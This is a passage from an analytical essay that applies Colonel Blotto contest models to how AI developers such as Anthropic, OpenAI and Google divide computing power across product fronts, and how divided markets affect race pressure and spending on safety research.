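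Christopher Harris and John Vickers used a similar structure in 1987 to describe a patent race, in which the first firm to win a set number of stages gets the patent. Luck affects who wins each stage in their model, but not in Konrad and Kovenock's. Konrad and Kovenock point out that in many models of such races, a firm stops trying once its rival's lead is large enough.

Prizes for single fronts give the laggard a reason to keep competing. Suppose winning any front brings 20, in addition to the 100 for winning two of the three. On the second front, the laggard now fights for 20 and the leader for 120. By Konrad and Kovenock's formulas, the laggard wins that front 8.3% of the time. If each front brings 100 instead of 20, the laggard wins it 25% of the time.

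In a best-of-five contest, a developer two wins behind is more likely to take the next front than a developer one win behind. With a two-win lead, the leader's overall victory is so secure that neither side's expected share of the overall prize depends on who wins the next front. Both compete only for that front's own prize, and each wins it half the time.

These results hold only when there is an overall prize and spending can vary. Each AI front brings in its own revenue, which makes complete discouragement less likely. If the total payoff is just the sum of the values of the fronts won, there is no overall prize and so no discouragement. Klumpp and Konrad's result that fixed budgets remove momentum suggests that any discouragement would affect how much a losing developer invests over several years more than how it uses the chips it already has.

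### Showing an allocation

Developers also reveal some of their plans before the contest on a front is decided. Rivals who see a large chip purchase learn about a developer's total budget but little about how it will divide the chips among fronts. If they see the developer hire a team of roboticists, they learn that robotics is one of its fronts.

Paarporn and Marden describe a model that shows what this costs. One side places part of its budget openly, in proportion to the fronts' values, and keeps the rest hidden. The rival sees the open part before it allocates its own budget. Applied to the running example on decisive fronts, in the General Lotto version, their formulas give these expected shares of the total value:

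| Part of its budget that a developer places openly | Weaker developer (60 against 100) | Stronger developer (100 against 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% |
| Half | 21% | 68% |
| All | 0% | 40% |

Showing its allocation hurts either developer, but the stronger one loses little by showing half, while the weaker one loses almost a third of its expected share.

An announcement can help the player who makes it if it forces the rival to decide immediately. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021), one player makes a binding public commitment of resources to a front. The rival then either matches the amount and takes the front, or withdraws from it. Either way, the two play the ordinary game on the remaining fronts. *When showing your hand pays off* proved that the weaker player never gains from such a commitment when both sides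 agree on the fronts' values.

The stronger player can gain, but only on a very valuable front and only by committing more than the rival's entire budget. In the running example, it would commit just over 60 units to coding, so the weaker developer couldn't match it. The stronger one would then have 40 units left against 60 on the other fronts, where it would expect a third of the value. If coding holds a share $v$ of the total, the announcement pays when

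$$v + \frac{1-v}{3} > 0.7$$

which means that coding must hold more than 55%. If it held only 20%, the announcement would cut the stronger developer's expected share from 70% to 47%.

A weaker player can also gain when the two sides value the fronts differently. Suppose there are only two fronts, and the weaker developer values coding at 95 and video at 5, while the stronger one has the opposite values. The formulas of Paarporn and colleagues give three equilibria for this game, in which the weaker developer gets 96, 94 or 30. In the equilibrium that is worst for the weaker developer, the stronger one needs only about 5 units to hold video and puts the other 95 into coding, because unused units are worth nothing to it.

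If the weaker developer publicly commits 22 units to coding first, the stronger one's best reply is to withdraw, and the weaker one gets 96. The announcement helps here by ruling out the bad equilibrium. Paarporn and colleagues found that announcing usually gains no more than 1% over the best equilibrium.

AI developers probably cannot make this kind of announcement. A company can promise to dominate coding and then move the chips elsewhere, and a rival that stays out this quarter can enter the next. The take-it-or-leave-it rule fits a bid for an exclusive contract better than a product launch. For ordinary launches, the model in which the rival sees the allocation and can still respond seems more realistic, and in that model revealing an allocation only hurts the developer that reveals it.

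### Diverting a common rival

A weaker developer has more to gain from a public move if its rival is also fighting someone else. *When showing your hand pays off* gives the example of a company that announces an investment in a niche market. Its larger competitor can then pay to stay in that market, or leave and use its resources elsewhere, perhaps against other companies.

In the underlying model, one large player fights two smaller ones, each on separate fronts. The large player sees their budgets, divides its own between the two contests, and then plays a General Lotto game in each. It prioritizes the opponent with more value at stake per unit of budget.

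Suppose the large developer has 100 units. Developer 1 has 80 units and contests fronts worth 150, and developer 2 has 70 units and contests fronts worth 100. Developer 1's fronts are worth more per unit it has, so the large developer sends about 92 of its units against developer 1. Developer 1 expects to win fronts worth 65.

If developer 1 publicly surrenders a front worth 50, it has 100 left at stake and the same 80 units, so developer 2 becomes the more attractive target. The large developer then sends only about 25 units against developer 1, which expects to win 84 from the fronts it kept. Developer 1 does slightly better, at 86, if it first commits 9 units to the front it will lose, because the large developer matches them to take the front and has 9 fewer units for everything else.

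Paarporn and Marden report, however, that a player never gains by publicly discarding part of its budget, because that makes it an easier target.

### Giving resources to another player

A player can gain by giving resources to another player. In *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008 working paper; journal version 2012), two smaller players can transfer resources between themselves before a larger one divides its budget. Neither cares how the other does, and neither can promise anything in return. Still, in some cases one gives units to the other and both end up better off.

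In one example, the common enemy has 100 units, and each of the other two has fronts worth 100 at stake. The giver starts with 90 units and the receiver with 10.

| | Enemy's units against the giver | Enemy's units against the receiver | Giver expects | Receiver expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 70 | 30 | 61.1 | 16.7 |
| Gift of 10 units | 60 | 40 | 62.5 | 25.0 |
| Gift of 10 units, enemy can't respond | 70 | 30 | 56.3 | 33.3 |

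Without the gift, the enemy needs only 30 units to dominate the receiver. The gift makes the receiver worth fighting harder, so the enemy moves 10 units from its fight with the giver to its fight with the receiver. If the enemy has already divided its budget when the gift is made, as in the last row, the giver only becomes weaker.

The giver also has to be much richer than the receiver relative to what each has at stake. If the receiver started with 40 units instead of 10, the same gift would lower the giver's expected winnings from 77.8 to 77.0. Kovenock and Roberson suggest Lend-Lease as a historical case. The United States sent the Soviet Union about $9–11 billion in aid during the Second World War, apparently without expecting repayment, while both were fighting Germany on separate fronts.

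A gift of resources from one ally to the other benefits both only in some cases. Shah and Marden (2024), in *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, let the allies transfer fronts as well, and found that in almost every case some joint transfer of resources and fronts makes both allies better off.

### Renting chips to rivals and buying their shares

Large technology companies supply AI developers that they compete with. According to Epoch AI, the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which build their own models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic and Google.

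This resembles Kovenock and Roberson's alliance in some ways. The suppliers have more resources than their own AI products need, and other developers can often see a large deal before they set their own budgets. A deal that strengthens Anthropic in coding might lead OpenAI to defend coding, leaving it fewer chips for a front where the supplier competes.

But the suppliers get paid. In the alliance model, the giver benefits only because the enemy is diverted, and in the example above that benefit was just 1.4 out of 100. Rent or shares are enough to explain a supplier's behavior without it. SpaceX's tenants are also each other's rivals, so it is hard to say who the common enemy would be. Rent well below the market price, offered to only one rival, would be better evidence of a strategic motive.

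The model also keeps the allies on separate fronts, whereas Google and Anthropic both sell coding models. Renting to a direct competitor strengthens a rival on the landlord's own fronts, which a gift to an ally on other fronts doesn't do. Suppose a landlord and its tenant have 60 units each, and both face a leader with 100 on the same five lottery fronts. The landlord's chance on each front is 27.3%. If it rents 20 units to an outsider, its chance falls to 20%. If it rents them to the tenant, its chance falls to 18.2%, because the tenant uses them against it.

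The landlord should therefore want about a quarter more rent from the competitor than from an outsider, unless the competitor could easily rent the same chips elsewhere, in which case turning it away would achieve nothing.

An investor that owns a tenth of a rival developer gets back roughly a tenth of the profit that the developer takes from it, so it loses less when that developer wins a front than when anyone else does. The investor therefore has a reason to compete less hard on the fronts they share. The allies in Kovenock and Roberson's model have no such reason, because they never compete on the same front.

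## What AI developers have done with their budgets

In the classic game with decisive fronts, when two developers have unequal budgets, the stronger one should put something on every front and the weaker one should leave some empty, though nobody can predict which. Whether fronts are decisive or noisy, when a developer publicly concentrates its resources on a few of them, its rivals should move resources there too. On lottery fronts, two developers with the same priorities should both compete everywhere, so an empty front is also a sign that AI competition isn't a plain lottery.

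The best-documented test of the Colonel Blotto model is the rivalry between Anthropic, which concentrated on coding and business customers, and OpenAI, which had more computing power and tried many products at once. As the model predicts, Anthropic left fronts empty and OpenAI responded. Contrary to the model, OpenAI, the stronger contestant, abandoned a front as part of its response, and Anthropic never hid its choice of fronts.

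### Anthropic's concentration on coding

In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that edits and tests software. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, reports that OpenAI followed with coding agents in April and May. Claude Code still grew quickly, reaching $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) by February 2026, when Anthropic's total was $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Claude Code therefore made up 18% of sales, but coding's share of the business is larger because other companies pay to build coding tools on Anthropic's models. PitchBook (2026) put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%.

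Anthropic was much weaker among consumers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini.

OpenAI spread its efforts more widely. Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists the video generator Sora, the web browser Atlas, new hardware and shopping features for ChatGPT. Former employees described a period of strategic confusion when computing power shifted unpredictably between teams. These shifts weren't a mixed strategy, which is meant to prevent rivals, rather than a company's own staff, from predicting how it will allocate its resources.

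### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

OpenAI first narrowed its plans in December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". He told staff that the company would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*). The pressure came from Google as well as Anthropic. But OpenAI soon began testing adverts in ChatGPT, and Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay free of them.

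The larger change came in March 2026. Quartz reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff at a company-wide meeting to stop being distracted by "side quests" and called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call". She wanted the company to concentrate on coding and business customers.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The Sora app, launched on September 30, 2025, had reached first place in Apple's App Store but failed to keep its audience. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives the product's end date as April 26, 2026, less than seven months after the launch. Tech Brew's *OpenAI gives up on Hollywood dreams* reports that OpenAI also closed the service that let other companies use Sora, and that Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI ended along with Sora.

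This is good evidence that developers respond when a rival concentrates on one front, since Simo named the rival. But OpenAI responded slowly. It had a coding agent within two months of Claude Code's launch, but its leaders took more than a year to prioritise coding over other products. During that year Anthropic faced something like a locked-in rival, which is one of the conditions that favour specialising.

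If Anthropic split 68 units evenly between two of five lottery fronts while OpenAI spread 100 evenly across all five, Anthropic would have a 63% chance of winning each of its two. That chance would fall to 40% if OpenAI moved nearly all its units to those two fronts.

Anthropic's run rate rose from $19 billion in March to more than $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum Group. Growth slowed only in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 47% after rising by 144% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. Sacra adds that Anthropic's price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, while OpenAI was also cutting prices aggressively.

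From outside, better models and lower prices from OpenAI could be either a delayed response or the result of ordinary luck in research and ordinary price competition.

### Where the freed chips and staff went

OpenAI hasn't published how many chips Sora used. Tech Brew reports that closing Sora freed resources while the company was focusing on an upcoming model codenamed Spud, and that the Sora team moved to work on world simulation models for robotics.

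If Spud was a general model, the chips moved from video to shared training that strengthens many fronts, rather than directly to coding. The Sora researchers moved to a neighbouring field, not to coding. Their skills were useful there, since OpenAI had presented Sora from the start as a step towards AI that understands the physical world. A developer's staff and its computing power are therefore best treated as separate budgets.

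OpenAI was also expanding quickly. Epoch AI puts its planned spending on computing power in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. A company growing that fast can close a product in March because it is short of chips, then want it back when more arrive. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was planning to bring Sora back. If it does, OpenAI will have left the video front empty for a while, as a guerrilla would, although it announced its departure publicly.

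### Anthropic has broadened, within limits

Anthropic added many products in 2026. Sacra describes tools for making documents, slides and visual designs, a service that looks for security flaws in software, a legal product, and a workbench for scientists. In September, Anthropic began merging its chat product with Cowork, its agent for office work.

Most of these products are for businesses and use the same abilities as Claude Code: reading files, running programs and working through long tasks. Sacra lists no video generator among Anthropic's products. Anthropic has therefore opened new fronts close to the one where it was already strong, and can serve them with largely the same general models. That fits the model of spillovers between fronts better than it fits a guerrilla strategy.

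Opening a front can also reduce a developer's sales on another, because a developer that sells models to other companies may lose the customers it starts to compete with. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. The Blotto game leaves out this effect, since entering a new front uses only the resources that a contestant puts there.

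### Why the stronger developer gave up a front

In a two-player contest with Anthropic, which had no video product, OpenAI could have held the video front with very little effort. But its rivals in video were Google, xAI and a number of start-ups, and it couldn't have beaten them with so little.

The prediction that a company will compete on every front is much weaker when it has several strong rivals, because contestants in the game then often put only a little on a front, and a company that can build only a weak product may prefer to have none. OpenAI and Google had nearly equal computing power, and Anthropic was competing hard with OpenAI in coding, so OpenAI's retreat from video isn't very surprising.

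OpenAI also had fewer chips to spare than its total suggests, because it used so many to serve customers. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of spending on computing power where available. The figures for Anthropic and for OpenAI in 2024 are based on press reports of internal documents. Those for the two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are based on their filings for share sales.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
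|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's research share fell by about a third in a year as its products grew. By these figures, Anthropic's research budget was about 0.8 times OpenAI's in 2025, compared with 0.68 times for all chips. The gap may have narrowed further since. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports fourfold annual growth in spending on computing power at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 0.8 times what OpenAI spent that quarter if OpenAI spread its planned $50 billion evenly over the year.

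However, Anthropic's spending overstates its supply of chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of the quarter's total, about half, went on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that the company usually contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. Because it can also buy at short notice, its budget within a quarter is not strictly fixed.

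### Anthropic's choice was public and stable

The record fits worst with the prediction that developers will hide how they divide their budgets. Anthropic has sold itself as a coding company since early 2025, and OpenAI could see that Anthropic had no video generator. Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign went further by publicly ruling out advertising as a source of revenue. When whoever spends more on a front wins it outright, and developers agree on what each front is worth, a weaker developer would lose by revealing its choices this way.

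One reading is that these aren't decisive fronts that both companies value equally. Anthropic may value coding more than OpenAI does, in which case it can specialise openly without being worse off. Its prospectus gives this some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, the business plan centres on having AI improve itself, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A company that sees coding as the way to automate research has a reason to value it beyond what programmers pay. But OpenAI has the same ambition, so the two companies may value coding almost equally.

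Anthropic could also vary its focus within coding, announcing that it competes there but keeping secret whether it is working on web development, security or chip design this quarter. Outsiders would see a stable choice of one large front and miss a guerrilla strategy on the smaller fronts inside it, and they don't have the figures to check whether this is happening.

### Predicted shares and market shares

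The shares below come from applying the formulas for five equal fronts to Epoch AI's median estimates of computing power. The middle columns are calculated as if each developer faced only OpenAI, and the last column as if all five companies competed in one lottery on each front.

| Developer | Share against OpenAI, decisive fronts | Fronts left empty, decisive fronts | Share against OpenAI, lottery fronts | Share in a five-way lottery |
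|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | – | – | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 45% | 0.5 | 48% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 1.6 | 41% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 29% | 2.1 | 36% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 17% | 3.0 | 26% | 10% |

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes leaked accounts that put OpenAI's at $13.07 billion. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue was therefore 26%, which is below both predictions for a contest with OpenAI alone but doesn't show that Anthropic used its chips badly.

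Timing alone could explain the gap. The chip estimates are for the end of December, while the revenue covers the whole year and came from models trained earlier, on fewer chips. A comparison made a few months later would give a very different answer, because Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025.

The developers' accounts aren't directly comparable either. Futurum Group points out that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the cloud company's cut. A developer that counted only its own share would report less revenue from the same customers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these cloud companies, according to Strauss and O'Reilly.

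Colonel Blotto theory takes budgets as given and predicts who wins, but an AI developer's budget depends partly on the result. A developer with many customers rents more chips to serve them, so winning a market raises its measured budget. Chip shares could therefore closely match revenue shares even if extra chips won no customers.

The value of the fronts is also unknown. The theory predicts each developer's share of their total value, which could differ a lot from its share of this year's sales if developers are competing for later profits. A developer's share of one market is also little evidence about the whole. If enterprise coding were a lottery front between Anthropic and OpenAI alone, PitchBook's 54% would imply that the proportion of its budget Anthropic gave to coding was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. But the proportions could also have been equal, if Anthropic's coding researchers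 got 1.7 times as much from each chip.

### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and MiniMax

Google best fits the prediction of wide coverage. It develops general models, sells coding tools, puts Gemini into its search engine, office software, phones and browser, and stayed in video when OpenAI left. But Google may cover many fronts because each one is cheap for it to enter. It already had businesses in most of these markets before Gemini, and Sacra points out that Google's own chips can make its models cheaper to run.

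Public data on Meta's chips are too imprecise to test the theory. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 0.35 to 0.94 times the median estimate for OpenAI. The theory predicts that Meta would leave three of five fronts empty at a time at the low end of that range, but would nearly always cover all five at the high end.

SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five, yet The Information lists it, under its old name xAI, with Google among the developers that kept working on video after OpenAI closed Sora. Udinmwen, however, reports that Elon Musk was sidelining SpaceXAI's image and video generator. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, the parent company, made its first profit as a public company because of its AI business.

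SpaceX rents chips to stronger rivals, whereas in the earlier example with high rents, only the stronger developer rented out chips. The formulas behind that example don't cover a developer with a budget as small as SpaceX's, and SpaceX may expect to earn more by renting out chips than by competing as a distant fifth in the race for the best model. Its small budget hasn't led it to put all its chips into a few well-chosen fronts.

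MiniMax is a Chinese developer that releases the weights of its language models and sells a video generator, Hailuo. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts MiniMax's research spending on computing power over a year at $141 million. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much in 2024. If they competed on decisive fronts of equal value, MiniMax would win nothing unless there were at least 36 fronts. But MiniMax earned $53 million in the first three quarters of 2025, so its markets can't be decisive fronts that OpenAI fully contests.

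Copying may be part of the reason. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. In Blotto, a contestant's spending never makes its rival stronger, but a leading AI developer's spending on a front can help everyone who learns from its models. That lets a developer with a tiny budget enter fronts it couldn't afford to open itself.

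MiniMax also offers the nearest thing to a public figure for spending by domain. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and Denain and Wu estimate that the video model used about 40% of the computing power for the company's final training runs. This roughly fits Friedman's rule for lottery fronts, which predicts spending in proportion to value. The fit isn't independent evidence, though, because the estimate for Hailuo ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and Denain and Wu defend the middle of that range partly by citing the product's share of revenue.

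### Other explanations for the retreat from video

OpenAI might have closed Sora even without competition from Anthropic. Generating video takes a great deal of computing power, more than language models do according to Tech Brew, and Constantin (2026) gives this as the reason for the closure in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. A developer short of chips should move them to the product where an additional chip earns the most, whatever its rivals are doing. In an article on why Sora lost to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) argues that growth now depends on whether a product's GPU time can be reused. On this view, the problem with video may be that generating clips does nothing for OpenAI's other products.

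Profit per chip explains the closure at least as well as the Blotto game does. But it doesn't by itself explain why Google, xAI and the start-ups stayed in video when they faced similar costs. Their chips may be cheaper, or a video product may be worth more to them.

Customers also gave OpenAI reasons to shift towards coding. Sora was losing users, while businesses were buying coding agents as fast as developers could supply them. Quartz reports that Codex's weekly users roughly quadrupled between January and March, to more than two million. Part of that growth came before Simo's speech, so some of the shift may have followed existing demand. Demand and rivalry are hard to separate, because OpenAI also learned the size of the market from Anthropic's success.

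Staff skills explain Anthropic's focus on coding better than they explain OpenAI's decision to close its video model. Early success with Claude Code probably helped Anthropic attract people who wanted to work on coding, and those people would make each of its chips more useful for coding. OpenAI clearly had people who could build a good video model.

Investors may have mattered too, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's discipline with OpenAI's heavy spending on computing power, and cites a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened as a result. Closing an expensive product could make OpenAI look more disciplined. But OpenAI wasn't short of money, having just raised $120 billion by Tech Brew's count. Anthropic's later spending is also hard to call disciplined, since by November its commitments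 came to $895 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure.

Neither company is necessarily maximising revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. That duty could keep it out of a profitable market, and an outsider who looks only at its products might mistake its absence for a competitive strategy.

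### Spending figures that would separate the explanations

One change of direction at one company fits every explanation above. To tell them apart, a researcher would need each developer's spending on coding, video, robotics and other domains for every quarter over several years, with research, serving and staff costs kept separate. The explanations would then predict different patterns:

| Explanation for leaving a front | Pattern in the spending figures |
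|---|---|
| Response to a rival | Spending moves to a front after the rival's spending there rises, even if profit per chip hasn't changed |
| Profit per chip | Cuts fall on the domain that earns least from its last chip, whichever rival is gaining |
| Staff skills | Chips leave a domain only after key researchers do, and results per chip differ between companies for years |
| Customer demand | Chips for serving customers move first, and research chips follow |
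| Investor pressure | Cuts cluster before share sales and reverse afterwards |

A sudden change in one developer's budget would be especially useful for testing whether its rivals respond to it. Suppose Anthropic gained a large block of chips because a data centre opened early. That wouldn't change what OpenAI earned from a chip in video that week. If OpenAI nevertheless moved chips from video to coding soon afterwards, it would be responding to its rival.

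Company filings don't yet contain such figures. Anthropic's prospectus divides revenue by how customers pay. According to Sacra, 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. Both categories can include programmers and lawyers, so the split doesn't show how much revenue comes from each profession. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the filing also omits how much text and data the models processed for customers and how much of the contracted computing power is in use. They expect the filing to set a precedent for other AI labs that go public.

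Rivals can't work out how a developer divided its budget among fronts from estimates of the computing power that went into its published models. Denain and Wu find that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research spending on computing power in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Rivals can't see which fronts that work was for.

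Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate computing power, and gives figures for the company itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of these figures, that research and development driven by AI used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of July. A company that can measure this could probably also measure its spending on coding or robotics, but it has less reason to publish the result because rivals could use it against the company.

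## What divided fronts do to race pressure and safety spending

A developer that gives chips to safety research can't use them to win a front. Safety research makes AI models less likely to cause harm, but in a Colonel Blotto game, spending on it amounts to holding back part of the budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind rivals that put speed first. If developers led on different fronts and left each other alone, they might race less intensely and have more to spare for safety.

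Some safety work helps developers win fronts. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that certain safety measures also advance a model's capabilities, and customers may pay for a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Competition mainly threatens the safety work that earns a developer nothing in the market.

### What safety work costs a developer

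A hypothetical example, which doesn't come from the literature on AI races, shows how the contest sets the price of safety work. Two developers have 100 units each and compete on lottery fronts worth 400 in total. Both follow Friedman's rule and divide their units in proportion to the fronts' values. If the contested fronts are worth $V$ and each side spends $x$ on them, one more unit is worth

$$\frac{V}{4x}$$

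With all 100 units in the contest, that comes to 1, so a developer gives up 1 for the first unit it moves to safety. Suppose instead that each developer has an assured lead on fronts worth 100, and they contest only the remaining 200. The same unit is then worth 0.5, so a developer gives up half as much by moving it to safety.

How much more safety work developers do depends on how much they value it. Suppose a developer already spending $s$ units on safety values one more unit at $20/s$. It puts about 17 units into safety when the whole 400 is contested and 29 when only half is. If the fronts are decisive, an extra unit spent on the contest is worth twice as much, and the two figures fall to 9 and 17.

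A weaker developer also gives up more for each unit of budget it moves to safety. With budgets of 100 and 60 and the whole 400 at stake, the last unit spent on the contest is worth 0.94 to the stronger side and 1.56 to the weaker one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a related danger, in which help for one developer pushes a less capable rival to cut corners on safety.

Leading on different fronts isn't enough to reduce the value of each developer's last unit this much. Suppose there are two fronts, coding and video. One developer values coding three times as much as video, and the other values video three times as much as coding. Each puts 75 units on its favourite and wins it three times in four. The last unit is still worth 0.75, because both developers keep competing for the front they like less. To reduce that value to 0.5, each would have to value its favourite almost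 six times as much as the other front. Race pressure falls when the developers have little interest in each other's favourite fronts, which a list of who leads on each front doesn't show.

### Gan's model of three racing labs

Gan estimates how much a contest speeds up AI development. In his model, three labs each divide their chips between research, safety and customers during the race to superhuman AI scientists described earlier, which he calls the takeoff period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes. Otherwise, every lab keeps a secure stake, and one also wins a commercial prize. A lab that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

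Slower development reduces the danger in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of that research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. But delay also means the labs spend longer running models that are already dangerous, so slowing down would increase the risk if the labs learned nothing from safety research.

Gan takes some of his inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three companies, and a takeoff that at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. He assumes that labs spend 5% of their chips on safety and that the prize is half of everything at stake. Like the research share of racing labs, these inputs are illustrative. The safety share is at least of a realistic size, since Anthropic estimates that safety work used 6% of its research computing power in July 2026.

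| Situation | Chips used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the whole prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs divide half the prize in advance and race for the rest | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule sets every lab's research share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row is the closest to developers with separate fronts. Gan calculates it with the prize at a quarter of the total stake instead of half, as it would be if the labs shared half the prize equally beforehand and raced for the rest. The labs would cut research by five sixths, but the chance of catastrophe would fall by only about a third.

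Gan's model has only one contest, so applying it to separate fronts is an inference. The labs in the model can't lead in different fields, and they gain nothing from serving customers. A developer with an assured lead in coding would still earn more by improving its coding model sooner, and the third row leaves out that incentive.

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The rest of the gap exists because a lab that causes a catastrophe bears only a third of the combined loss. If the labs had to count the full loss from their own research but still raced for the prize, the risk would be 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only 39% of the original gap. The contest's share therefore depends on which problem is removed first, and Gan's average over the two orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead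 of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average.

Separate fronts could at best end the contest between developers, but they wouldn't make a developer care about its rivals' losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how ignoring those losses affects deployment in a race between two firms. Suppose that deploying a system costs 10, that it has a 90% chance of being safe, and that a catastrophe would cost each firm 100. A firm that counts only its own losses deploys once the system is worth more than about 22. If it also counted its rival's losses, it would wait until the system was worth about 33.

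### Slower labs don't necessarily spend more on safety

Gan's model fixes the share spent on safety at 5%, so labs that race less hard spend as much on safety as before. The chips they take out of research go to customers. His results therefore support the claim that a weaker contest slows developers down, but they can't show that it raises safety spending.

He also tests a rule that makes every lab put a larger share of its chips into safety. With 10% of chips in safety, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 67.5%. With 25% in safety, they put all their other chips into research, and the chance is still 53.6%. Safer models make speed less risky, so the labs use part of the improvement to go faster. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.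 Gan expects that the accord won't slow the labs either, because it leaves each lab free to choose how much of its computing power goes to research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) leaves customers out of its model, so firms choose only between speed and safety, and any resources they take out of the race go to safety. Its main finding is that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and the risk rises.

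Separate fronts could lower or raise the number of developers racing each other. If developers stay off each other's fronts, each one faces fewer direct rivals. But a market with many separate fronts also lets more developers survive, and some of them may later join the race for general AI. In Gan's model, where every lab has its own chips, both the share of chips put into research and the chance of catastrophe rise sharply with the number of racing labs. Two labs put 11% of their chips into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three labs, the research share is 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%.

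Specialising elsewhere also doesn't protect a developer from the dangers of the race. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was competing, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. With enough firms, they all race even though each expects to be worse off if anyone builds the technology. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that in that case, giving every firm more resources makes the outcome more dangerous. With fewer firms, extra resources reduce the danger, because firms use enough of them for safety. A developer that no longer has to defend its video product is in a similar position to one that has received extra chips, so whether this raises or lowers the risk could depend on how many others are racing.

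In both models, restraint can spread. If one firm in Bueno de Mesquita's model credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too. Gan's labs also slow down, but not by much. When one lab cuts research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

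### When progress pays without beating anyone

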